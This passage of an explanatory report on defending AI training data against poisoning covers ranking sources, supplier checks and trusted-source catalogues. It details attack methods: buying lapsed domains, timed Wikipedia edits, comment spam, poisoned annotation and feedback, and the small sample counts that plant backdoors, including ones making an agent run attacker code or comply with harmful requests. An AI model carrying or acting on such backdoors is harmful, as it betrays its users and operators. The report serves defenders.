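# Protecting AI training data against poisoning: trusted-source catalogues, supplier checks and contracts

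## What data poisoning is and how outside data lets it in

Data poisoning is the deliberate altering or adding of training data to change how an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves. An attacker can do this without breaking into the computers of the organisation that builds the model, by tampering with material that the organisation will later collect, license or download. Most organisations that train or adapt models use a lot of outside material, such as web pages, public datasets, licensed collections, labels added by paid workers and text from other companies' models. People can change any of this material before it reaches the organisation. Organisations protect themselves largely through purchasing and record-keeping. They rank their sources by risk, keep a catalogue of trusted ones, vet suppliers, write contracts and test what suppliers deliver.

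### How a model learns, and what poison changes

A language model consists of adjustable values, often billions of them. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the values slightly to make the right word more likely. After enough repetitions, the values hold many patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. If an attacker puts a pattern into the text, the model learns it the same way it learns any other, and the training calculations do not distinguish honest examples from dishonest ones.

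Training normally has two stages. In pretraining, by far the larger stage, the model learns from general data, often a sizeable part of the public web. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task using a much smaller dataset, perhaps some thousands of example conversations. In one form of fine-tuning, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. An attacker can target either stage, and later training does not necessarily remove the effects of poisoned pretraining data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which behaviours planted during pretraining persisted through later training on instructions and human ratings. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model on clean data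 may therefore still inherit planted behaviours.

Much of the official advice on the subject comes from two joint government documents. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* (2025) in May 2025 with two other US agencies and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers data security through the whole life of an AI system. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the Australian government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, first published the other document, a guide to AI supply chains, in October 2025. It reissued the guide in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Directorate's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new advice on quarantine, which means holding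 outside data on an isolated system until it has passed its checks. Neither the NSA document nor the supply chain guide reports experiments of its own.

How easily people notice poisoning depends on what it does to the finished model. The crudest kind makes the model worse at everything. If an attacker labels enough spam as genuine and genuine mail as spam in the training data, the resulting filter will perform badly, and a routine accuracy test will expose it. Poisoning can also bias a model so that it does well overall but slants its answers on one subject or treats one group of people worse. Only a test of that subject or group will show the damage. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, appears.

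The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that tampering with a finished model can have the same outcomes, which they call availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. An investigator therefore cannot tell from bad behaviour alone whether to look in the training data or the model file.

Backdoors are an especially difficult kind of poisoning because ordinary tests can miss them. In a hypothetical case, a company fine-tunes a model to sort incoming email into safe and fraudulent, using examples it bought. Someone has added a few hundred fraudulent messages that all mention a supplier called Quillmere Freight and are all labelled "safe". The model learns to recognise fraud, but also to treat any message that mentions Quillmere Freight as safe. The company tests it on 10,000 real emails, none of which mentions the name, and it scores as well as a model trained on clean data would.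 Once the model is in service, fraud that mentions Quillmere Freight gets through. Testing on a set-aside part of the purchased data would not help, because the few poisoned messages in it would also be labelled "safe" and the model's wrong answers would count as correct.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes such attacks as leaving the model's behaviour on clean data normal. The triggers can look normal too. Researchers have built them from particular words, whole sentences and writing styles (*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, 2026), and a search for odd strings would miss a writing style. Attackers also don't need much material, as 250 documents were enough in the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

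### Who can change the data, and until when

Outside sources differ in who can reach them and in how long the opportunity lasts.

| Kind of source | Who could alter the data | When |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl: pages that software collects from across the internet | Anyone who publishes a page, takes over a site or buys a lapsed web address | Any time before the crawler visits |
| List of links: addresses with captions or labels, the content itself sitting on other people's sites | Whoever controls the site behind a link | From the making of the list until each user's download |
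| Editable site, such as Wikipedia | Anyone with permission to edit | Before the site copies its pages into a snapshot, and most usefully just before |
| Licensed proprietary set | The authors of the original material, the supplier's staff and subcontractors, an intruder in the supplier's systems | Any time before delivery |
| Paid annotation and human ratings | The annotators, their managers, anyone using an annotator's account | During the work, or while the agency holds the results |
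| Text generated by another company's model | The company running the model, or anyone who poisoned that model's own training data | During the other model's training, or as it produces the text |
| User feedback | Any user, including one person with many accounts | From release onwards, for as long as the organisation trains on feedback |

Data can still be poisoned after delivery. The NSA and its partners warn that it needs protection from insiders and intruders from the moment it arrives, so the buyer's own staff also belong in every row of the table.

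Web crawls are the hardest of these to check after the fact. With a list of links, a user could in principle compare a download with the original content, and Wikipedia has moderators who undo vandalism. A crawl has no original state to compare against, and no one is in charge of the whole. Web pages also change constantly for innocent reasons, so a change alone is little evidence of poisoning.

### Changed links and timed edits

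Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter a dataset, and studied the consequences. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could get bad data into a dataset in real use, and found two ways to do it.

Split-view poisoning exploits datasets distributed as lists of links. The publisher of a large image collection often does not distribute the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. It publishes millions of web addresses with a caption for each, and every user downloads the images separately. The list stays fixed, but the content at each address can change, so a later user may see a different picture from the one the publisher saw. Control of an address can change hands legally. Domains are registered for limited periods, and if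 an owner forgets to renew one or chooses not to, whoever buys it next decides what it serves.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten popular datasets sat on lapsed domains. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned pictures. That is roughly 40,000 images in LAION-400M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each dataset, according to the paper's text; its table gives somewhat lower shares. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, while the research was under way, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it. Its links had taken nearly a year to collect, long enough for some of the early ones to go dead.

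The researchers bought some lapsed domains from each list, served no images from them, and logged the requests they received. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones an attacker could have controlled by buying $1,000 worth of domains, and trained a model on the altered copy. The attack succeeded in about 60% of attempts to make the model misidentify a chosen picture, and in more than 90% of attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent.

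Frontrunning poisoning suits an attacker who can alter a page only briefly. Wikipedia's volunteers revert many malicious edits within minutes, but people who train models use snapshots of the site rather than the live pages. Wikipedia took these snapshots on known days each month, copying articles in a predictable order. An edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page.

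Carlini and colleagues used eighteen months of edit history, without making any edits themselves, to estimate that well-timed edits could have poisoned up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate leaves out account blocks and limits on the rate of editing, which the researchers expected to keep a real attacker well below that figure. However, it also allows only one attempt per article, and more attempts could raise it. Of 35 smaller editions in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than English, with a median of 8.2%.

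These estimates are for the web in 2022 and 2023, and publishers have since partly closed the first route. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. The researchers also added a hash check to the download tool that accounted for about three quarters of the requests they saw. The check is optional, so it protects only those who switch it on, and it also rejects images that a site has merely resized. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) still came without hashes.

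For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot until moderators had reviewed recent edits. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the later version of the paper reports no change in the procedure. In May 2025 the NSA and its partners still described the snapshots as predictable and called both kinds of attack viable threats, but they relied on the same 2023 study, so their description is not new evidence about the procedure. An organisation that uses either kind of source should assume it can still be poisoned this way unless the organisation has checked the particular dataset and version.

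### Data from suppliers, annotators, other models and users

Buying data from a company removes the risk from an anonymous stranger with a lapsed domain, but the buyer then has to rely on a chain of people it has never met. Suppose a company licenses 50,000 labelled conversations for $200,000 to fine-tune a model. Members of the public may have written the conversations, contractors may have labelled them, an employee will have merged the files, and a hosting company may have stored them. Any of these people could have altered some of the conversations, and the buyer doesn't see the data until the finished file arrives.

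A digital signature is cryptographic proof of who vouched for a file, but it gives limited protection here. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that such checks verify the data only against its source and cannot detect changes made before publication. If one of the contractors planted the poison, the supplier will unknowingly sign the poisoned file, and the signature will be valid.

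With paid annotation, an attacker may not have to change the text at all. An annotator can put the wrong label on a genuine message, or prefer the worse of two answers whenever a certain subject comes up. A reviewer who looks for suspicious content will find none, because the harm is in the annotator's judgement. Australia's Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre treated human attacks on data labelling as a separate danger from data poisoning and counted both among the less well-known risks of AI, according to iTnews' *Poison pill a risk to AI*. The broader definition of poisoning includes both, since a label is training data too.

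Text from another company's model is attractive because it is cheap and plentiful. But the buyer depends on training data that it cannot see and that the other company may not be able to vouch for either. The NSA and its partners warn that poison can pass from a compromised model to models built on top of it. It seems reasonable to have the same worry about models trained on a compromised model's text, although the agencies do not say this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to prefer real data to generated data, but the reason they give is the bias that generation can introduce, not poisoning.

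An organisation can check a licensed dataset once, before training, but user ratings and corrections keep arriving after release, often from people whose identity it does not know. A group of accounts acting together can skew this feedback in one direction for months. The NSA and its partners ask organisations to secure new feedback to the same standard as the original training data and to repeat their verification each time they add some.

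### Evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that joint reporting on AI data security has "confirmed" that adversaries are poisoning training data. They are almost certainly referring to the May 2025 document, in which the NSA and its partners name no poisoned dataset, victim or date. The closest statement in that document is a general one that malicious actors use data poisoning to corrupt the learning process.

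The evidence cited for the danger to web data comes from Carlini and colleagues, who looked for real attacks and found none. They searched two image datasets for domains that had changed both their owner and their pictures. In one dataset, the only match belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements. In the other, nothing they examined looked malicious. The search covered one route into two datasets in 2022, so it cannot rule out poisoning elsewhere or since.

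The supply-chain guide also cites research that it doesn't name. Its original edition, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), states that around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The March 2026 edition replaces the percentage with "several organisations", and the agency's published list of changes gives no reason. The figure probably came from a survey that the polling firm Censuswide ran for ISMS.online, a seller of compliance software also known as IO. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that 26% of 3,001 security managers in the United States and the United Kingdom said their organisations had been victims.

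This is weak evidence for so large a claim. The managers were describing their own organisations to a pollster working for a company that sells protection. Some may have counted any corrupted data as an attack, while others may have missed a real one because victims don't notice a working backdoor. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* says that people had until then thought such attacks more theoretical than widespread. Neither outlet describes any of the hundreds of cases that the percentage implies.

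The agencies may know of incidents they cannot publish. For everyone else, the case for controls rests on how open and cheap the attack routes are. Buyers have no sound figure for the yearly probability of an attack to use in a risk assessment.

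## How few poisoned examples are enough, and which sources to check first

Researchers have measured roughly how much poisoned data an attack needs. The amount is often small, and it depends on the training stage and on what the attacker wants the model to do. An organisation can use those differences to decide which sources to check first.

### Poisoned documents in pretraining data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues published in October 2025, tested whether the size of an attack should be measured as a percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure it that way, which made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training text could be more than a hundred thousand documents.

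Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). They gave larger models more text, as developers usually do, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset, intended to make the model answer with gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

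The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 and 500 on models of every size tested. The researchers judged success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. A rise of 50 on their scale means noticeably garbled text, and the models where the attack worked ended training with rises above 200.

The table shows the share that 250 documents made up of each model's standard dataset, which had about 20 tokens per parameter. The last column gives the number of documents an attacker would have needed if every model had required the same share as the smallest one.

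| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The 250 documents affected even the largest model, so their percentage of the training data did not decide the outcome. A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn what follows the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. A bigger dataset is then easier to attack, because it draws on more places where someone could put the same 250 documents.

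A second set of experiments used a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. The share of poisoned data varied from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

Souly and colleagues state two main limits. They did not establish whether such backdoors survive the realistic later training that turns a raw model into a product. They also planted only a few simple behaviours, and more complicated ones might need more poisoned data.

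Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The poison was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's code whenever a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. With 250 poisoned documents, no model produced it. With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, the largest model produced it on 1.4% of the prompts that contained the trigger, in a single training run. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents, the figure was 10.5% for a trigger made of rare characters and 92.7% for an ordinary-looking folder path. For the folder path, a single attempt succeeded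 about half the time.

The figure of 250 poisoned examples is for a simple behaviour, measured before any later training. Data with fewer is not necessarily safe, and an attack with more does not necessarily work. Even for simple behaviours, "near-constant" is an approximation. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training as well as with its size.

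### Poisoned fine-tuning examples and ratings

Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes even fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, on data that included poisoned examples, which taught it to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

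The researchers found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German in more than 80% of triggered answers, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records. Teaching it to comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than it had with Llama. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), which reviews other fine-tuning experiments, also describes successful attacks with tens of examples, often less than 1% of the data.

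For the hypothetical company that licenses 50,000 conversations for $200,000, 90 poisoned conversations would be enough if the German experiment is a fair guide. That is 0.18% of the delivery, or $360 of the price. The number would depend on the company's training settings. In datasets of 1,000 records, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. The learning rate controls how far each example shifts the model, so a lower rate gives some protection, though 90 conversations are still very few.

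The evidence on human ratings is less clear. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which poisoning 0.5% of the ratings data planted a backdoor, and others in which reversing 0.3% of the preferences manipulated the model. In a set of 50,000 ratings, those shares would be 250 and 150 ratings. But a percentage measured at one dataset size cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned ratings or their share. One set of tests, PoisonBench, suggests that it depends on the share. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, the effect in those tests rose with the logarithm of the poisoned percentage. If that holds generally, adding honest ratings weakens the effect of poisoned ones, but slowly.

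A model can also learn a poisoned preference without acting on it much. In one experiment from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a tenth of the preference pairs rewarded hostile remarks about AI whenever the subject came up. After training, two models gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than the clean one in about 99% of pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%, but they made such remarks far less reliably on new prompts. The paper suggests that this kind of training widens the gap in probability between two answers without necessarily making the preferred one likely.

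Attackers can reach this data without working as annotators. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an ordinary user who can only type prompts and vote answers up or down. Such a user cannot write the training text, but can get the model to produce a false statement and then vote for it. In simulations, hundreds of these interactions were enough to insert false facts, invented financial news and insecure programming habits. The main experiments used 2,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned. One user would rarely supply a tenth of a large company's feedback, so the result applies most directly to organisations that collect little feedback or train on small batches.

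### Adding clean data to outnumber the poison

In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners recommend adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. They recommend this only when there are few poisoned examples, and say it works only while the model is being trained.

Experiments by Souly and colleagues, published five months later, contradict most of this. The poisoned examples were few in every case, so the condition held, and clean data already far outnumbered them. In fine-tuning, mixing in a hundred times more clean data barely helped. In pretraining, the researchers trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and 250 poisoned documents still worked.

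Clean data did help when it came after the poison. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples brought the attack's success close to zero. Further clean pretraining also weakened the German backdoor, but slowly, and the rate depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Examples that directly opposed the planted behaviour worked fastest. After training on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers, the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo switched language far less often. Defenders can rarely do this, because choosing such examples requires knowing what the attacker planted.

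The agencies behind the guidance also suggest creating the extra data by slightly varying existing examples. No experiment here tested that, but it looks risky when nobody has identified the poison, since the process would copy poisoned examples along with clean ones. An organisation with a limited supply of data it trusts would do better to save some for the end of training than to mix it all in at the start, though this may still not remove a backdoor. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived three stages of clean training, and at the highest dose their success rate hardly changed between the first stage and the last.

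### Comments on web pages

An attacker who needs 250 documents in a pretraining set still has to get them there. Buying lapsed domains or timing edits to Wikipedia reaches only particular datasets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines another route, posting comments on ordinary web pages and waiting for a crawler to collect them.

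The HALFLIFE method estimates the chance that a comment ends up in a training set by multiplying its chances of passing each of three stages. The researchers ran pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, through the filters of Dolma 3, an open dataset.

1. The page has a comment section. They found one on 3.4% of 181,857 pages.
2. The comment is still there after software has reduced the page to plain text. This was true of 71.9% of comments.
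3. The page passes the filters for layout, language and quality. Of the pages that reached this stage, 5.5% passed.

The product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. At 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 comments in the final data must try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which automated software could easily do.

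The true cost could be higher for several reasons. Graf and colleagues did not post on real websites, to avoid harming them, so they did not measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would remove. In their wider survey of pages with comments, only about 23% accepted posts from people without an account. They also sampled only pages the crawler had already visited, so the estimate leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns.

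The target of 250 is also uncertain. It comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the test comments averaged under 40 words. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text in better prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, gibberish poison survived in only 1.2% of documents, but plain claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65%.

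They therefore used brand claims to test how comments affect a model. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing small amounts of poisoned text that favoured, for example, Citroën over Renault. They scored each model by how often it assigned a higher probability to the favoured brand's version of a sentence, with 50% meaning no preference.

| 1.3-billion-parameter model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
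|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| Poison at 0.001% of tokens | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| Poison at 0.1% of tokens | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest. Poison without question-and-answer labels, which is harder to filter out, left no measurable shift in the largest model after tuning. Even the lowest dose was far more than 250 comments. For the largest model it was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length tested. At a 0.13% success rate, an attacker would have to try more than seven million pages.

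This trend with size is the opposite of the one Hu and colleagues reported, where larger models kept more of the backdoor after clean training. The two teams planted different things (a mild preference and a fixed command) and trained the models differently afterwards, so neither result is enough to predict what would happen in a commercial model many times larger.

Advertisements, another possible way to put text on other people's pages, did not work. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages. Most slots were empty because the archive stores a page before a browser loads its advertisements. When the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared, but inside sealed frames that text extraction cannot read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser. A developer can therefore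 focus on comments, for instance by removing them before training.

### Ranking sources by risk

These results suggest four questions to ask about each source.

A source that strangers can alter deserves more suspicion than one that only identifiable, accountable people can alter.

**How many records can one party place?** This number should be compared with the number of poisoned examples that worked in experiments, which was about 50 to 90 for fine-tuning, 250 for pretraining, and perhaps a few hundred for ratings. One party may be a person with many accounts. The NSA and its partners suggest trusting crawled material only when it appears on many different sites, but a comment that one person posts on thousands of sites would pass that test.

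**How late in training does the organisation use the data?** Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes fewer examples than in earlier training, and less clean training follows to weaken their effect. The exact position of the examples within fine-tuning is a poor guide to how well they will work. Souly and colleagues found that spreading them throughout fine-tuning usually worked best, and that placing them at the very end could fail if the learning rate had fallen by then.

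The need for checks depends partly on what the model will be allowed to do. A planted command can be a disaster in an agent, whereas a planted brand preference in a drafting tool is a nuisance. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the harmful command took far more poisoned data to plant, but the possible loss is large enough to justify checking anyway.

No study shows how to weigh the answers against one another, so scoring each from 1 to 3 is as defensible as a more elaborate method. Suppose the company with the 50,000 conversations runs one model as a customer service assistant that issues refunds without approval, and another as a drafting tool whose text employees edit. The supplier used 40 contractors, who each labelled about 1,250 conversations. Customers can rate the assistant once per order.

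| Source | Who can write | Records one party can place | When used | What the model may do | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed conversations | Supplier's staff and contractors (2) | 1,250 per contractor, over ten times what is needed (3) | Fine-tuning (3) | Issue refunds (3) | 11 |
| Customer ratings | Any customer (3) | A handful, because of the limit (1) | Fine-tuning (3) | Issue refunds (3) | 10 |
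| Web crawl | Anyone (3) | Hundreds, with automated posting (2) | Pretraining (1) | Draft text (1) | 7 |
| Scanned books from a national library | The library (1) | Any number (3) | Pretraining (1) | Draft text (1) | 6 |

The company should check the purchased conversations first and most thoroughly, even though anyone can write to the web pages it crawls. A single dishonest contractor could poison more than ten times as many conversations as the experiments needed, and this data goes straight into a model that handles money.

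Small decisions can change the ranking. If the company dropped the limit of one rating per order, a customer with a few automated accounts could submit thousands of ratings, and ratings would move to the top with 12 points. If it let the drafting tool send emails on its own, the crawl and the books would each gain two points. The company should score its sources again whenever it changes what a model may do or who may contribute, even if the data has not changed.

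## Building and maintaining a catalogue of trusted data sources

An organisation can only rank the sources it knows about, so it needs a data inventory, which lists the datasets in use. A catalogue of trusted sources is a separate list of the datasets that staff may use, with the conditions on each. Comparing the two reveals any datasets that staff have used without approval. It also reveals approved datasets that nobody uses, and the organisation should probably withdraw those approvals.

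The LAION-5B dataset of captioned images shows why the inventory matters. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, recount how in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Developers had already built many image generators on it, and nobody could list them all. Although this wasn't poisoning, a company that learns a public dataset has been poisoned also has to work out which of its models used it.

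### Finding every dataset in use

Training logs and configuration files are a better place to start a catalogue than invoices and licences, because they list the files that each model read. Invoices and licences show what a company bought, but not what its staff downloaded for free. For every model in service, someone should be able to name the data used at each stage of training. Network logs can then show files that were downloaded from dataset hosts but don't appear in any recorded training run.

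Researchers often keep copies of datasets on their own machines, and cryptographic hashes help to identify which copies are identical. Suppose the company with the 50,000 licensed conversations finds four files with the same name. Three have the same hash, so they are identical. The fourth differs because a researcher removed some duplicates and saved the result under the old name. The company should record that explanation, since malicious editing would also have changed the hash. Compressing a file or converting it to another format changes its hash too, so the company should also search for copies by name and ask the researchers.

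A purchased model is harder to list because its training data came from somebody else. The NSA and its partners recommend that developers give assurances about the data and sources they used, and that buyers be cautious if they don't get them. The inventory should record the model's name, version and hash, and whatever the developer disclosed. The hash identifies the file, but as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, it cannot confirm that a particular training procedure produced the model, because repeating the training would not give an identical file. If the developer disclosed nothing, the inventory should list the training data as unknown.

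For text generated by another company's model, the inventory needs the model's name and version, the date the text was generated, and the instructions staff gave the model. The date matters because a company that offers a model over the internet can replace it without telling customers, so two batches generated a month apart by the same service may have come from different models.

Many companies also record users' questions, the model's answers and users' ratings in their own products, and later train on them. Companies don't buy this data, so it won't appear in purchasing records. It keeps growing, so the company should list it in dated batches.

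For licensed data, the inventory should also name the supplier's own suppliers, such as the agency that hired the annotators and the company that stored the files. The buyer will have to ask the supplier for these names before signing a contract.

### The HITRUST and FINOS requirements

HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' information security, requires both a dataset inventory and a separate "catalog of trusted data sources" in its certification for AI systems. The inventory must record where each dataset came from and how sensitive it is. The catalogue must cover sources used for training, testing, validating and fine-tuning models, and for retrieval. Organisations must review and update it at least every six months.

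Retrieval here means looking up documents while a model is in use and adding them to the user's prompt. It doesn't change the model, but a false document can still change an answer. Test data belongs in the catalogue because someone who alters it may be able to hide the damage done by poisoned training data.

HITRUST does not define "trusted" in this requirement or list what a catalogue entry should contain. A company could apparently meet the wording with a list of five websites that someone looks over twice a year, although assessors also examine the policies and procedures behind the list.

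A company can also "inherit" the catalogue requirement by relying on another organisation's assessed controls. This makes sense if it uses somebody else's model unchanged, since only the developer can control the pretraining data. If the company fine-tunes the model or adds documents for retrieval, it should keep its own catalogue for that data. It should not expect a data supplier to hold the certificate, because HITRUST offers it to organisations that provide AI systems and excludes those that only provide datasets.

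The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), an industry group for financial services, is developing a stricter control called *Data Provenance and Source Vetting*. It requires an organisation to explicitly approve the source of any data and document the data's provenance before anyone uses it for training or retrieval. Data from unvetted sources must not enter production systems, which serve real users. Both rules apply however sensitive the data is.

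A company could reasonably adopt both the FINOS and HITRUST requirements, with approval before use and a review every six months, because FINOS sets no interval for reviewing approvals and the HITRUST catalogue requirement doesn't explicitly ban unlisted data. It should also watch for experimental models that become products. The FINOS ban covers only production systems, so a team might train a prototype on unvetted data and release it a year later, when nobody remembers what data was used.

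### What an entry contains

Neither organisation prescribes a set of fields, but a useful entry has to identify the data exactly and show why somebody approved it. The table shows how the entry for the 50,000 conversations might look soon after delivery. The supplier, dates and reference numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset and state | Customer service conversations, version 1.0; quarantined |
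| Owner | Head of the customer service AI team |
| Supplier | Tarnbrook Data, with 40 labelling contractors hired through an agency |
| Exact version and hash | 50 files delivered on 2 November 2026; hash of the file list begins 7c1e90b4 |
| Collection method | Paid volunteers wrote the conversations; contractors labelled them; every record carries a contractor number |
| Permitted uses | Fine-tuning the customer service assistant; no other model, and no use as test data |
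| Risk rank | 11 out of 12 |
| Test results | Files match the supplier's hashes; content tests unfinished |
| Contract reference | Licence DL-0417, $200,000 |
| Next review | 2 May 2027, or sooner if the supplier changes its owner, contractors or hosting company |

The owner must answer questions about the data and arrange its reviews. Listing the owner by job title works better than by name because people leave.

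The version and hash tie the approval to particular files. Software can hash each of the 50 files and then hash the list of results, so that one short code covers the whole delivery. The hash is needed even when the supplier provides a version number because, as Cesarano and Monperrus warn, a supplier may change how it cleans its data, or a crawling service may change how it removes duplicates, without announcing a new version. They recommend recording the state of the source when the data arrives, including the time, the source's identity and the structure of the data.

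If a contractor turns out to be dishonest, the company can use the contractor numbers to find and remove that person's work, about 2.5% of the total, instead of having to distrust all 50,000 conversations.

The entry bans using the conversations as test data because test examples from a poisoned delivery would share its wrong labels.

The catalogue entry also needs protection. The NSA and its partners warn that an attacker might alter the descriptive records that accompany a dataset, and advise organisations to check that these are complete and consistent before training. Organisations cannot rely on the permitted-uses field if someone can change "no other model" to "any model" without leaving a trace.

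### Record formats

A spreadsheet can hold these fields for a dozen datasets. For larger catalogues, a standard format makes it easier to exchange records with suppliers and check them automatically. Four formats cover different parts of an entry.

SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for listing the components of a piece of software. Both can now hold an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the datasets, models and software used to build an AI system. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. An SPDX record can describe how a dataset was collected and processed and list the models trained on it. CycloneDX, a project of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit security group, added support for models and datasets in version 1.5 in 2023. Its records can name the people responsible for a dataset. Both formats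 can include hashes, so they suit a company that wants to trace a bad dataset to the models trained on it.

Croissant, a metadata format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, records where a dataset's files are, how they fit together and what each column means, so that different training tools can load the same data. It also has a field for each file's hash. Dataset hosts can generate Croissant records automatically, so a record doesn't show that a person has examined the data.

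The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote its provenance standards mainly for businesses that buy and share data. The first full version, also from 2024, covers a dataset's source, history and permitted uses, including consent and licensing. These details help a buyer decide whether it may use the data, but they don't show whether someone tampered with it.

For the example purchase, the company could ask the supplier for a provenance record in the Alliance's format and use SPDX or CycloneDX to link the dataset to its own models. It would still have to keep its own record of the risk rank, test results and approval decision, since these depend on how it plans to use the data. All four groups revise their formats, so the contract should name the version the supplier must use.

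A supplier can enter false information in any of these formats, deliberately or by mistake. A hash in the record lets the buyer check that the files are the ones the supplier described, but not that the description is accurate.

Tools that produce signed evidence of how software was made only partly help to trace an AI model's origins. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that two leading frameworks for such evidence, SLSA and in-toto, cannot represent the ancestry of AI models. A model may descend from several datasets and from another company's model, which had its own datasets, and running the same training twice gives different results. The links in an AI bill of materials are therefore often claims that the buyer cannot verify by repeating the work.

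### From proposal to retirement

Each catalogue entry needs a status that people and software can check. HITRUST and FINOS leave the details to each organisation. The following arrangement would work for a company with a small security team.

| State | Meaning | Who puts an entry in this state | What training software may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Someone wants the data, but the company doesn't have it yet | Any employee | Nothing |
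| Quarantined | The data has arrived on an isolated system | The engineer who receives it | Nothing; only testing tools may read it |
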